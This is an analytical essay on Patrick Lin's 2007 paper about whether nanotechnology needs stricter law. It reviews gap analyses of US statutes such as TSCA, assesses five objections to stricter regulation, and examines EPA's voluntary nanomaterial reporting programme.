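# Patrick Lin's "Nanotechnology Bound" (2007) and the question of whether a new technology needs new law

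## Checking existing law for gaps: nanotechnology in 2006 and 2007

In *Nanotechnology Bound* (2007), the philosopher Patrick Lin asked whether nanotechnology needs stricter laws or whether existing laws are enough. He examined the argument that nanomaterials may do harm and that current law does not ensure their safety. Stricter laws would be hard to pass even if this argument were sound, and Lin suggested an alternative to them.

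Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials engineered at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a scale at which a substance can behave differently than it does in bulk. By 2006 such nanomaterials were on sale in ordinary shops, and American lawyers and policy analysts were going through federal statutes one at a time to see whether they covered the new environmental, health and safety (EHS) risks. This kind of check, called a gap analysis, bears on the second half of the argument that Patrick Lin examined, the claim about current law. The most important statute was the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the main federal law on industrial chemicals, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers.

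### Nanomaterials and their early safety record

*Managing the Effects of Nanotechnology* (2006), by J. Clarence (Terry) Davies, was the most thorough of the early gap analyses. Davies wrote that a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide and a red blood cell about 7,000. As particles shrink below 100 nanometres, they have far more surface for their weight, which makes them more reactive, and quantum effects start to alter how they conduct electricity or absorb heat. For example, Davies wrote, a material that conducts electricity at ordinary size may become an insulator at the nanoscale, or the reverse. Forest fires and diesel engines also give off particles this small, but the regulatory debate was about those manufacturers make on purpose.

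*Size Matters* (2007), by the law professor Albert C. Lin, listed cosmetics, sunscreens, stain-resistant clothing, paints, electronics, tyres, tennis rackets and foods among the products that already contained nanomaterials. Albert Lin was not part of Patrick Lin's project and reached a different conclusion. The free particles in a skin cream can enter the body much more easily than material fixed inside a larger object, such as a circuit. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research programme in Washington for which Davies wrote his report, opened a public inventory in March 2006 with 212 products, 31 of them cosmetics. By late 2007 it listed over 500 products from 22 countries, according to Davies and David Rejeski's *Overseeing the Unseeable* (2007). The count relied on manufacturers to identify their own products, so the true number was unknown.

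Some early toxicity findings were alarming. Jennifer Kuzma collected several in *Nanotechnology Oversight and Regulation* (2006). In one experiment, nanosized particles of polytetrafluoroethylene, the non-stick polymer, killed rats 30 minutes after exposure, at a dose considered safe for larger particles. Carbon nanotubes caused inflammation and fibrosis in the lung, and the single-walled kind were more toxic than quartz, itself a serious hazard. Titanium dioxide and silver particles, both already on sale, impaired cells in culture.

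None of this showed how a sunscreen affects the person wearing it. Cells in a dish aren't protected by skin, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still supporting studies of whether the zinc oxide particles in sunscreens get through skin. Few researchers had looked at exposure through the skin or gut. For fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon, the evidence ranged "from highly dangerous to probably benign", in the words of Matthew Nordan of the analyst firm Lux Research. Davies called the knowledge rudimentary but thought it was enough to justify concern, which seems fair.

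### Five possible responses

A government in this position can do five things, in rising order of ambition:

1. Enforce existing law. The FDA, for instance, can ask the Justice Department to go to court over a cosmetic that injures people.
2. Write new rules under an existing statute. EPA can change who must notify it about a chemical without asking Congress for new powers.
3. Amend the statute, for example by adding words to TSCA that expressly cover nanomaterials.
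4. Pass a new statute written for the technology.
5. Create a new agency to run it.

Enforcement and rulemaking need no vote in Congress. The US government had taken this approach to biotechnology in 1986, when the White House issued a Coordinated Framework telling agencies to regulate genetically engineered products under existing laws. Officials came to regulate engineered microbes as toxic chemicals under TSCA and engineered plants as "plant pests". Kuzma took this as evidence that old statutes can be adapted to new technologies. But Davies argued that people had disagreed from the beginning about whether the framework was adequate, and that agencies had gradually come to treat engineered products as a special category anyway, partly because the products did not fit the old categories.

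### Davies's search through the statutes

Davies had drafted the original version of TSCA while on the staff of the Council on Environmental Quality. He began his 2006 report assuming that no new statute was needed, but changed his mind as he worked through the existing ones. He told United Press International's *Nano World* (2006) that most statutes don't account for the way nanomaterials behave, many programmes lack resources, and several laws don't provide the necessary legal authority.

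The agencies' lack of resources is the easiest problem to measure. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, responsible for consumer products across the United States, had about 900 staff in 1980 and 446 when Davies wrote. He said that was "not enough to answer the mail". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, responsible for millions of workplaces, had fallen from 2,950 employees to 2,208 over 25 years.

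TSCA was a harder case because it covered harm through air, water or any other route and let EPA impose almost any restriction on a dangerous chemical. But if EPA lacked the information to judge a new chemical, it could delay or prohibit manufacture by showing that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", which it could not show without that information. Another ground was large production volume combined with significant exposure, but new chemicals usually start in small volumes. Companies were therefore better off running no safety tests than running them and finding a risk.

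EPA faced worse obstacles in regulating chemicals already in use. It had to choose the "least burdensome" regulation and defend it in court with substantial evidence. EPA spent ten years on analysis for its asbestos rule, but a federal court struck the rule down in 1991, partly because EPA had not weighed the costs and benefits of every other way of regulating asbestos.

A company had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, but not before making one already on the agency's list, the TSCA Inventory. The act defined a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity", and in 2007 EPA took the position that particle size does not change that identity. Under that reading, a company could make nanoscale titanium dioxide without notifying EPA, because titanium dioxide was already on the Inventory. A material with a novel molecular structure would still count as new. Davies and Rejeski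 expected that most nanomaterials would not count as new and would reach the market without review.

The air and water acts had a different defect. Their standards mostly limit the mass or concentration of a pollutant, and they depend on instruments that can detect it and equipment that can capture it, neither of which was good enough for nanoparticles. The Clean Air Act had a standard for fine particles, but it covered everything below 2.5 micrometres. Nanoparticles are at most a twenty-fifth of that width, so larger particles would account for nearly all the weight of any sample.

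Cosmetics law was weaker than any of these. Makers did not have to register with the FDA, file their ingredients or report injuries, and the agency could not order a recall. Davies thought it only a slight exaggeration to call cosmetics in the United States unregulated. Drugs and medical devices already needed FDA approval before sale, and he saw no reason to regulate nanoscale versions under a different system.

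Several of these laws were relevant to a Samsung washing machine that released small particles of antibacterial silver into each load. It was a consumer product and its main threat was to water, but Davies and Rejeski noted that officials were considering it only under the federal pesticide law.

### Weight as a regulatory threshold

Davies's complaint that the law ignored how nanomaterials behave was largely about weight. EPA's rules exempted chemicals made in quantities of 10,000 kilograms a year or less from the ordinary new-chemical notice, and he estimated that this exempted almost every nanomaterial. Such a threshold assumes that a small weight means a small risk.

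A gram of material has more surface area when it is divided into smaller particles. A sphere of diameter d has a surface area of πd² and a volume of πd³/6, so its surface area per gram is 6/(density × d). Titanium dioxide has a density of about 4.2 grams per cubic centimetre. A gram of it ground into spheres 2 micrometres across has about 0.7 square metres of surface, roughly the area of a small desk. In spheres 20 nanometres across, the same gram has about 71 square metres, roughly the floor area of a modest flat. It also contains a million times as many particles, because the diameter of each is 100 times smaller.

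If harm is proportional to surface area, 100 kilograms of the fine powder would do as much harm as 10,000 kilograms of the coarse powder, but if it is proportional to the number of particles, 10 grams would be enough.

Those two answers differ by a factor of ten thousand, and in 2007 nobody knew which was closer to the truth. Davies and Rejeski thought surface area and surface conductivity were more likely to be useful measures than weight, and that the right measure might differ between nanomaterials. Mary Ellen Ternes, who wrote the American Bar Association's *ABA SEER CAA Nanotechnology Briefing Paper* (2006) on the Clean Air Act, concluded that regulators would have to count particles. The case against using weight was strong, but it did not establish what regulators should use instead.

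### The case for the laws already in force

Most commentators at the time thought existing statutes were sufficient, as Albert C. Lin acknowledged, though he disagreed. In a concept paper for a voluntary reporting programme, EPA described TSCA as a "strong framework" for new and existing chemicals. Lynn Bergeson and Joseph Plamondon wrote in *TSCA and Engineered Nanoscale Substances* (2007) that the agency had significant authority under the act and was already using it.

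The bar association gave the fullest legal statement of this view. About 100 members of one of its committees formed seven teams, assessed the main federal statutes and presented the results to EPA officials, according to the *ABA Journal*'s *The Good, the Bad and the Tiny*. In their papers, dated May and June 2006, the teams acknowledged that nanomaterials are unusual. Ternes conceded that current methods of sampling and controlling air pollution fail on nanoparticles and that mass is the wrong unit, but argued that the Clean Air Act gave EPA enough authority to develop better methods. She and Davies agreed on nearly every technical fact but disagreed about whether a problem counts as a gap when an agency has the power to fix it.

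The team on pesticide law had the easiest case, because that law requires registration before sale and lets EPA demand safety data. The association's *The Adequacy of FIFRA to Regulate Nanotechnology-Based Pesticides* (2006) found "ample statutory authority" in the law and noted that consumer products using silver nanoparticles against microbes were already on the market. That authority had not yet produced much regulation ten months later, when an EPA official told a bar association teleconference that no registered pesticide claimed to contain nanomaterials, as Technology Law Source reported in *Update: EPA, FIFRA and Nanosilver Issues* (2007).

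The team on TSCA ran into more opposition. It proposed to treat nanoscale versions of listed chemicals as existing chemicals and to deal with any concerns through "significant new use rules", which let EPA require notice before anyone puts a known chemical to a new use. The advocacy group Environmental Defense replied in *A response to ABA's "Regulating Nanomaterials Under TSCA Section 5"* (2006) that EPA had issued only 41 such rules for existing chemicals in the life of the act, against 1,309 for new ones, for which a faster procedure was available. A rule about new uses also could not cover a use already under way. The group also disputed the reading of "molecular identity", pointing out that the Inventory already had separate entries for different physical forms of carbon and of silicon dioxide.

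Environmental Defense dismissed the TSCA paper as the work of the chemical industry. The suspicion has some basis. Staff of Dow Chemical and the pesticide trade group CropLife America helped write the pesticide paper, and Bergeson, who chaired the association's environmental section during the project, was outside counsel to the American Chemistry Council's nanotechnology panel. Environmental Defense also had a cause to advance, but its count of rules came from EPA's files and is the most informative number in the exchange.

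Other opponents of a new statute cared less about legal authority than about cost and timing. Sonia Arrison of the Pacific Research Institute, a think tank in San Francisco, told *Nano World* that new regulations "would be a disaster at this point" and preferred modest regulation with an emphasis on self-regulation. Nordan feared that a new law would slow the industry down and thought it might be premature, given how little anyone knew. He was willing to let officials adjust existing rules or adopt interim measures. Davies agreed in part, writing that delay could be deadly to small firms with little capital. But he argued that the technology would keep changing quickly for decades, so waiting for it to settle would mean years of exposure with no oversight.

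Kuzma agreed with Davies about the danger, but she agreed with the bar association that existing statutes were sufficient, and she wanted mandatory oversight under them at once. EPA could interpret "molecular identity" loosely or declare the nanoscale a significant new use, and the FDA could classify nanoparticles in food as additives, which need approval before sale. She thought the government lacked the will to use these powers. Davies had argued that a new statute would be easier to pass than repairs to the old ones, but Kuzma asked why politicians who would not pay for enough inspectors under the present laws would enact a new one. She was even more skeptical of new agencies. Some experts thought the Department of Homeland Security, created to improve coordination, had put up new barriers between offices.

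Kuzma's argument works for some of the gaps. The 10,000-kilogram exemption was EPA's own regulation, and EPA could rewrite it. Staff numbers depend on budgets, so a new statute without money would not raise them. But TSCA itself required evidence of risk before EPA could hold back an untested chemical, and it also contained the "least burdensome" test. EPA could not interpret either requirement away, however willing it was. EPA's decision on particle size, which came after Kuzma's article, also exposed a weakness in relying on generous interpretation, because the agency was free to choose the narrow reading and did so.

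### Two proposals for a new statute

Davies wanted to shift the burden of proof from the government to manufacturers. Under his proposed law, a manufacturer would submit a "sustainability plan" for each product containing nanomaterials, with a life-cycle analysis, test results, proposed labels and restrictions, a schedule for later reporting and an explanation of why any remaining risk was acceptable. EPA would approve the plan, approve it with changes or refuse it. To keep the work manageable, he was ready to exempt perhaps 80 or 90 percent of products. He also left out products already properly reviewed under other laws, such as drugs and pesticides, but included cosmetics. He pointed out that the scheme could easily become much like TSCA if the burden returned to the government and companies could sell after 90 days unless officials went to court.

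Albert C. Lin's proposed statute put less weight on approval and more on disclosure and money. Every product containing nanomaterials would require notification and a label. Products with free nanomaterials would also go through screening and monitoring after sale, and their makers would have to post a bond to cover damage that might emerge later. The bond, the distinctive part of the proposal, would make the company bear some of the cost of not knowing the risks, which gives it a reason to research them. It would also secure money for people the product harms, even if the research comes too late for them.

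EPA might have imposed some of the notice requirements under TSCA, but Albert C. Lin preferred a separate statute because it would face fewer legal challenges and could cover consumer goods and FDA-regulated products together. In Technology Law Source's review of *Size Matters* (2007), the reviewer objected that Albert Lin wanted each label to compare the nanomaterial briefly with its bulk form but never explained what information the comparison should contain.

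## Testing the case for stricter law: Lin's argument and five objections

Davies and Albert C. Lin both found current law inadequate and proposed a new statute. Patrick Lin examined the reasoning that leads from inadequate law to a new statute. He was research director of the Nanoethics Group, a research and education organisation founded in 2003. The group said it had no agenda, but it worked with nanotechnology companies and hoped to help the industry avoid biotechnology's defeat in the "battle of public opinion", a phrase *NanoEthics today* (2007) quoted from the group's website.

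Lin's paper began as a talk at the International Congress of Nanotechnology in San Francisco on 2 November 2006. He gave a version of it early the next year at a symposium of California's environmental agency, then published it in 2007 in *NanoEthics* (volume 1, issue 2, pages 105–122). He returned to the subject in the 2010 book *What Is Nanotechnology and Why Does It Matter?*, written with the philosopher Fritz Allhoff and the IBM scientist Daniel Moore. Its chapter on regulation is 30 pages long, and the contents list at the bookseller Fishpond shows that about 18 of them cover objections to "the Stricter-Law Argument".

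### The argument, premise by premise

In his abstract, Lin attributed the argument to experts who think that nanomaterials on the market are possibly harmful, so that stronger and new laws are needed to make sure they are safe. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Nanomaterials already on the market may harm consumers or the environment.
2. Current laws do not ensure that these materials are safe.
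3. Stronger or new laws would make them safer than any other available response would.
4. The gain in safety would be worth the cost of those laws.
5. Therefore, governments should adopt stronger or new laws.

Premise 1 and the conclusion come from the abstract, and premise 2 is implicit in it. Premises 3 and 4 are a reconstruction. The conclusion does not follow without them, because a government could accept that nanomaterials are risky and the law is weak but still find that new laws would not work or would cost too much.

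In its announcement of the talk, the Nanoethics Group (2006) listed five objections: Other Harms, Self-Regulation, Status Quo, Precautionary Principle and Ordinary Materials. It later called Other Harms and Self-Regulation the two strongest and summarised them. It only named the other three, but each name fits an argument people were making publicly at the time. The announcement also gave Lin's verdict that the argument "seems defensible", so he evidently thought none of the five refuted it. A reviewer for Technology Law Source (2007) found the paper's analysis of each objection brief but thoughtful, and free of political bias.

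### Other Harms

This objection challenges premise 4 by claiming that new rules would stunt a young industry and cause economic damage and other harms. Lin himself warned in the announcement against "knee-jerk" regulation, especially in the United States, because new rules are expensive for business and society.

Stricter law could also hurt people outside the industry. A contributor to a debate in the Los Angeles Times argued that the United States had an ethical obligation to pursue nanotechnology research, and that holding back would mean ignoring death and hardship in developing countries. This is a good reason not to obstruct medical research, but a stricter law on sunscreen would not obstruct it, and Davies's proposed statute excluded drugs.

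The objection also assumes that the industry would do well under existing law. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, law professors at Arizona State University, gave reasons to doubt this in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (2009). They argued that a single accident can destroy trust that took years to build. Their examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the death of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial, and StarLink, a genetically modified maize that got into human food although regulators had approved it only for animal feed. They also quoted an Intel executive who told Congress that attention to the safety of genetically modified organisms had lagged behind their arrival on the market, and that the resulting public concern had held back their commercial potential.

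The three accidents show that weak oversight can harm the industry it was meant to spare. But all three happened in regulated fields, so they aren't evidence that a law protects an industry's reputation.

The cost of a new rule depends on what it requires. A small firm could easily afford to tell EPA what it makes, but it might not survive the product-by-product approval that Davies proposed. Other Harms is therefore a serious objection to such an approval scheme but a weak one to a reporting rule.

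### Self-Regulation

The Nanoethics Group summarised this objection as the view that it is better for the industry to regulate itself than for agencies that know less about it to impose rules. If that is right, premise 3 is false, because there is a better response than law. Sonia Arrison argued for self-regulation in a column quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Arrison calls for strong self-regulation in nanotech*. She wrote that scientists were well aware of the dangers of nanoscale particles and were working out proper methods as the technology developed. The institute had published guidelines based on experience in biotechnology, where Arrison saw great technical progress and little danger to the public. But federal agencies had overseen American biotechnology since 1986, so its record is not one of self-regulation.

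Companies probably understand their own materials better than EPA does. But they also need a reason to act on what they know, and concern for the industry's reputation may not be enough.

Suppose 20 firms sell nanomaterials, and proper safety testing costs each of them $1 million a year. Each firm that skips the tests adds a 1 percent chance of a scandal that year, and a scandal would cost every firm $20 million in lost sales. A firm that skips its tests saves $1 million and adds at most $200,000 to its own expected losses, so skipping pays, whatever the other firms do. But if all 20 skip, the chance of a scandal is about 18 percent and each firm expects to lose $3.6 million, so they would all be better off if they all tested. A legal penalty with an expected cost above about $840,000 a year would make testing the cheaper choice for each firm.

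These figures are invented, but the same trap exists whenever a firm pays the full cost of its own caution and bears only a small part of the damage from its carelessness. Firms that deal with one another for years can sometimes escape it by punishing those that cheat. Lin cites Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), a book on cooperation between self-interested players who meet repeatedly, and an article by W. J. Witteveen on a "self-regulation paradox" (2005). But to punish cheats, firms would have to know who was skipping tests, and in 2007 nobody had a reliable list even of the products that contained nanomaterials.

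The interviewee in MIT Technology Review's *Can Nanotech Be Regulated?* (2006) said that even some firms confident of managing their own risks wanted a regulatory programme eventually, since "one bad apple" could spoil the barrel. The interviewee favoured adding one legal duty to EPA's voluntary programme. Companies would have to tell the agency what they were doing, but would not have to run any tests. Firms that came forward would then not be at a disadvantage to firms that kept quiet.

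That proposal answers most of the objection. The industry's greater knowledge is a reason to let it design the tests, but not to let each company decide whether to disclose that it has not run them.

### Status Quo

Defenders of the status quo denied premise 2. One of them argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Nano-protecting the public* that nanotechnology companies already answered to EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and other agencies, under the same laws as every other manufacturer. On this view, the agencies needed more information about nanomaterials to work out how the existing rules applied.

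But TSCA discouraged companies from producing that information, so a manufacturer could be fully answerable to an agency that had no way to learn whether the product was dangerous.

Chemicals can also stay in use for a long time before regulators act. Teflon pans had been in kitchens for decades by January 2006, when EPA sought reductions in PFOA, a chemical used to make the coating. Lin cites the agency's press release.

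Marchant and colleagues used the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses's list of what goes wrong when law falls behind technology. There may be no suitable restriction on a new risk, or it may be unclear how an old law applies. Old rules may regulate the new technology too much or too little, or become obsolete. Most of these problems appeared in the gap analyses, which included the dispute over what counts as a new chemical and the weight exemption.

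So the objection is wrong as a general claim about American law, but it holds for drugs and pesticides, which officials had to review before sale. For those products, the stricter-law argument fails at its second premise.

### Precautionary Principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved harm. A mild version holds that lack of proof doesn't justify delaying cheap protective measures. A severe version would keep a product off the market until its maker proves it safe. The stricter-law argument starts from the claim that nanomaterials *may* be harmful, so a critic can object that it depends on some version of this principle. The critic can add that the principle is unreasonable, because almost anything may be harmful, including the loss of a useful product. This is an objection to premise 4, since a mere possibility of harm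 seems too little to justify a definite cost.

Some campaigners wanted severe measures. In a 2003 report that Lin cites, the ETC Group, an advocacy organisation, argued for a global moratorium. Kimbrell, in *Governance of Nanotechnology and Nanomaterials*, argued on precautionary grounds for law specific to nanomaterials, with the burden of proof on manufacturers.

But a government can have good reason to require tests without accepting any precautionary principle. Take a product that would bring $20 million in benefits and has a 5 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm, and suppose that a $2 million test would reliably reveal the danger. The three options have these expected values:

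- Selling it untested is worth $15 million, the $20 million benefit less $5 million of expected harm.
- Testing it first and selling it only if it passes is worth $17 million, which is 95 percent of $20 million less the price of the test.
- Banning it is worth nothing.

Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports the test here but not the ban. The test is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2.5 percent.

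In 2007 nobody knew whether the chance of harm from a given nanomaterial was above or below a figure like that. A precautionary principle can help with that uncertainty, but the mild version is enough. Results such as the deaths of rats from non-stick polymer particles had already made the danger more than a bare possibility, and the leading proposals were mostly for notices, tests and bonds, with few outright bans.

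The 2010 book has a separate chapter on the precautionary principle. According to one reviewer, Allhoff, Lin and Moore considered a version that recommends bans to prevent catastrophes with only a small chance of happening, and they argued against precaution as a first response to nanotechnology. If that is right, they rejected a principle that the stricter-law argument does not need. The reviewer also criticised them for holding that the risk matters, rather than who bears the burden of proof. This is a good criticism, because when nobody knows the risk, the burden of proof determines whether the product goes on sale in the meantime. Under TSCA, it had also affected whether companies looked for the risk at all.

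### Ordinary Materials

Engineering a material to be small does not by itself make it dangerous. The Los Angeles Times contributor who defended nanotechnology research also pointed out that everyone has been exposed all their lives to nanoparticles from car exhaust, asphalt and sea salt. If nanomaterials are ordinary materials, premise 1 gives no special reason to worry about them.

This argument is weak as it stands. Car exhaust is familiar but not harmless, and the Clean Air Act has a standard for fine particles. And manufacturers make nanomaterials precisely because they behave differently from the same substance in bulk.

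Marchant and colleagues offered a better version, arguing that regulators should not single out products made with a particular technology unless there is evidence that it is riskier than the alternatives. Their main example was herbicide-resistant crops. Breeders can produce the same trait by genetic engineering or by exposing plants to chemicals or radiation. The second method is less precise and probably causes many other mutations, yet regulators put the heavier burden on the engineered crop, which is arguably safer. The European Union required authorisation, labelling and tracing for all food with genetically modified ingredients, although its scientific advisers thought that such products were probably safer than conventional ones.

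They saw signs of the same prejudice against nanotechnology. In Germany in 2006, dozens of people reported breathing injuries within days of the launch of a bathroom cleaner called "Magic Nano", and several went to hospital. Activists called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. The German government then announced that the product contained no nanotechnology, and public interest faded, although the injuries had not changed.

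This principle rules out a law that treats everything below 100 nanometres as dangerous, but it allows stricter treatment of particular materials where there is evidence of a difference, as there was for the non-stick polymer. The "Magic Nano" case may even support stricter law for all consumer sprays, because if an ordinary spray could put people in hospital, the existing law may have been too weak.

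Existing law was not neutral between large and small particles. EPA's exemption was based on weight, so makers of fine and coarse powders could produce the same number of kilograms without the ordinary notice, although the fine powder has far more surface area and may do far more harm. To treat the two powders equally, EPA would have needed a different threshold for nanomaterials. Marchant and colleagues' principle can therefore require a special rule for nanotechnology as well as forbid one.

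### How Lin's verdict changed

In 2006 the argument seemed defensible to Lin, but he thought political realities might force a compromise, "perhaps until an actual victim is identified". In the 2007 abstract he wrote that stricter laws would face formidable practical challenges, "even if they are warranted". These statements are compatible, because an argument can be defensible without being correct, and Lin leaves open in the abstract whether this one is correct.

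According to the same reviewer, the 2010 book by Allhoff, Lin and Moore went further and concluded that stricter law did not seem justified at present, though it might be later. Lin had earlier proposed a compromise because the laws would be hard to pass, but by 2010 he and his co-authors apparently doubted that governments should pass them yet. The reviewer, who was critical of the book, also reported that they agreed more regulations were needed but wanted the industry to write them. If so, they had largely accepted the Self-Regulation objection, which had not defeated the argument in 2006.

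### Rules, statutes and what either can fix

Someone can want more regulations and oppose stricter law only if the two are different. That distinction matters to the conclusion of the stricter-law argument, although Lin wrote in a note to the 2007 paper that he would use "laws" and "regulations" interchangeably because the distinction was "not material to this discussion". Kuzma, who wanted mandatory oversight under the existing statutes, would accept the conclusion if "laws" includes an agency's rules and reject it if the word means only statutes.

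The distinction also affects Lin's point about practical challenges. A new statute has to pass Congress, which, as Marchant and colleagues noted, is unlikely to update a law except in rare moments of political attention and may not revisit it for years or decades. An agency can write a rule without a vote in Congress. Rulemaking is still slow, because the agency must complete many required analyses and may lose in court, but some of the changes Davies wanted faced only those obstacles. The difficulty of passing a statute was therefore no reason to put off rewriting the weight exemption.

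Relying on rules also has a drawback. The Environmental Defense Fund (2008), which had disputed the bar association's reading of TSCA, argued that an incremental approach would inevitably fail as materials changed. It said EPA had already given convoluted explanations of why nanoscale forms of existing chemicals were not new, and would soon face more dynamic materials and mixtures of the biological and the chemical. The prediction is plausible, but statutes can also become outdated, and Congress is slower to fix them than an agency is to revise its rules. Marchant and colleagues suggested that any law on nanotechnology should expire or undergo independent review at regular intervals.

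Lin noticed a further weakness in Premise 3. He asked whether new or stronger laws would be enough to fill the gap, even if current laws are inadequate. The reviewer for Technology Law Source took this as a hint that the long-term answer might be different laws written for the new science, rather than just more or stronger ones.

That is right for some of the gaps. A statute could remove TSCA's demand for evidence of risk. But no statute could have given inspectors an instrument good enough to count the nanoparticles in a factory's exhaust. Albert C. Lin acknowledged a similar limit in his own proposal, according to Technology Law Source. The notices and labels he proposed would depend on standard names for nanomaterials, which scientists had not yet developed.

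## Choosing an interim plan: Lin's proposal and what happened afterwards

Even when new law is hard to pass, governments have to decide what to do about products already on sale. In 2007 Lin suggested "running faster to catch up", a phrase Technology Law Source quoted. Scientists would speed up safety testing to start closing the gap in the data, while officials drafted rules to bring in if the tests revealed a serious problem. Research and development would continue in the meantime. Lin admitted that this compromise raised questions and would probably be temporary.

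In their 2010 book, Allhoff, Lin and Moore proposed a "plan B" in which the industry would also regulate itself while the testing went on. Self-regulation seems to be a later addition, since Technology Law Source's summary of the 2007 plan doesn't mention it and Lin's abstract lists it among the positions opposed to more regulation. The addition matters because a government could follow the 2007 plan and still compel companies to report what they make, whereas plan B left reporting up to the companies.

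### What would end the interim

A temporary plan needs some event to end it. In the Nanoethics Group's 2006 announcement, that event was the discovery of an actual victim. By 2007, Lin had a different one, a serious problem in the test data.

The remark about a victim was mainly a forecast of what politics would allow, and a reasonable one. The legal researchers Diana Bowman and George Gilligan observed in *The Private Dimension in the Regulation of Nanotechnologies* (2010) that nothing produces new regulation like crises, disasters or scandals. But a government that used the remark as a rule for when to act would be too late for any disease that develops slowly.

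Asbestos, the obvious example, causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that usually appears decades after a person first breathes in the fibres. Suppose a product exposes 10,000 new people a year, 1 percent of them eventually develop a fatal disease, and the disease takes 30 years to appear. By the time the first victim falls ill, the product has exposed 300,000 people, of whom 3,000 will get the disease. Banning the product then would save none of them. If the disease took only one year to appear, a ban at the first illness would limit the total to about 100 cases.

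The comparison with nanomaterials had some support. Bowman and Gilligan cite a 2008 pilot study in which carbon nanotubes placed in the abdominal cavities of mice caused asbestos-like damage. They also cite scientists who warned against extending the result to all nanotubes, and others who doubted that the experiment reflected how people are exposed. Even so, the study gave warning in 2008 of a disease that might not appear in people until the late 2030s. A warning like that could set off Lin's 2007 trigger but not the victim trigger.

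Someone also has to connect the victim with the product. Mesothelioma can be traced unusually clearly to one cause, but scarred lungs have many possible causes. In 2009 doctors in Beijing reported severe lung damage in seven women who had worked with a polyacrylate spray in a badly ventilated room. Two of them died. The doctors had found nanoparticles in the women's lungs and suspected they were the cause, but other scientists thought the chemicals in the room might explain the injuries. In the 2006 "Magic Nano" case, people were injured, but the product did not use nanotechnology. A government waiting for a victim might have acted by mistake in 2006 and then failed to agree on whether to act in 2009.

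Lin's later trigger depends on someone doing the tests, which were slow and expensive. Rejeski, in *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier*, gave a cost estimate for assessing just 190 nanomaterials then in production. It ranged from $249 million, with streamlined tests and optimistic assumptions about hazards, to almost $1.2 billion for a fuller set of tests. The fuller set would take 34 to 53 years, about as long as mesothelioma can take to appear.

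### Criticisms of plan B

A reviewer of the 2010 book found its support for plan B weak. Allhoff, Lin and Moore had suggested that better testing might make new laws unnecessary, at least for a time. The reviewer replied that testing complements regulation but cannot replace it. A test can show that a particle inflames the lungs, but someone still has to decide whether to allow, restrict or ban the product.

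A defender could point to the contingency rules in the 2007 plan, which were meant to turn test results into decisions. Davies's proposed statute also needed test results, so money spent on testing would not have been wasted if Congress had later passed the statute. This defence works for the 2007 version, but it doesn't support the claim that better tests might remove the need for law, unless the tests find no dangers or companies withdraw dangerous products voluntarily.

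The reviewer also complained that the book did not treat the harm from waiting as an ethical issue. *Getting Nanotechnology Right the First Time*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for urgency because manufacturers were already making thousands of tons of nanomaterials a year, and understanding the risks and writing suitable regulation would take a long time.

Acting early also has drawbacks, as Marchant and colleagues argued from the example of engineered crops. A statute takes years to pass, so a government that wants one still needs an interim plan, and Lin's can serve as one. But a government can also use it as an excuse not to start on the statute, and nothing in the plan prevents this.

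The reviewer's remaining objection was that the book had recommended EPA's voluntary reporting programme as a good example of the approach, although the programme had failed to engage the industry.

### EPA's voluntary programme

EPA launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program on 28 January 2008. Its Basic Program asked companies to send in existing information about their nanomaterials within six months, and its In-Depth Program asked them to sponsor new tests. EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings, according to its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009).

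By the July deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had sent information on 91 nanomaterials. By 8 December 2008, 29 had sent information on 123 nanomaterials, and seven more companies had promised to take part. The analyst firm Lux Research thought as many as 1,000 companies might be making or using nanomaterials, according to *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research*.

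EPA then compared the submissions with the website Nanowerk's database of materials for sale and with the consumer inventory of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. It estimated that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be commercially available. Coverage was somewhat better when counted by underlying chemical. The submissions covered 28 of the 91 existing chemicals that EPA found companies probably sold in nanoscale form, but for 13 of those 28 they described only research and development.

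The 90 percent figure is rough, because the lists contained some products outside TSCA and nobody had verified all of the manufacturers' claims. But even if only half of the listed materials were on sale, companies would have left out about 80 percent of those.

Most submissions described the material, its uses and the company's precautions, but very few included studies of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. Many companies claimed some of their information was confidential, which limited what EPA could publish. Only four companies joined the In-Depth Program, all with carbon nanotubes or another carbon nanoparticle. EPA concluded that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

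EPA nevertheless called the programme a success. It had gained information in under a year that it would not otherwise have had, and had found several companies that needed to file TSCA notices for nanotubes and fullerenes. The submissions also covered 12 of the 14 materials in a testing programme run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Jim Willis, who directed EPA's Chemical Control Division, thought the response "pretty good" for a voluntary scheme. Britain's scheme did worse, with 11 submissions in more than two years.

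These are fair points about a survey, but Lin's plan needed faster safety testing, and the programme did very little to speed it up.

Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, blamed the industry in *State-level nano regulation*. He wrote that an advisory panel had recommended in 2005 that EPA develop mandatory and voluntary reporting together, and that the industry had helped persuade the agency to pursue only the voluntary kind. Denison was an advocate in this dispute, but EPA's own figures show the low participation he complained of.

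### When self-regulation is credible

Bowman and Gilligan argued that self-regulation needs credibility, transparency, independent oversight and sanctions. They compared four industry schemes for nanomaterials, including a code of conduct at the chemical company BASF and a risk framework that DuPont wrote with Environmental Defense. Under a third, the Responsible NanoCode, companies were expected to report each year on what they had done and explain any omissions. When the schemes began, none had compulsory reporting, independent monitoring or outside audits.

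Bowman and Gilligan still thought it too early to call the schemes failures. Scientists had not established safe exposure levels for many nanomaterials, so a code could contain little more than general principles. Bowman and Gilligan also thought the lack of penalties might matter less than critics supposed, because a well-known company has a reputation to lose. That is plausible for BASF or DuPont, but much less so for a start-up that sells powder to other manufacturers and is unknown to the public.

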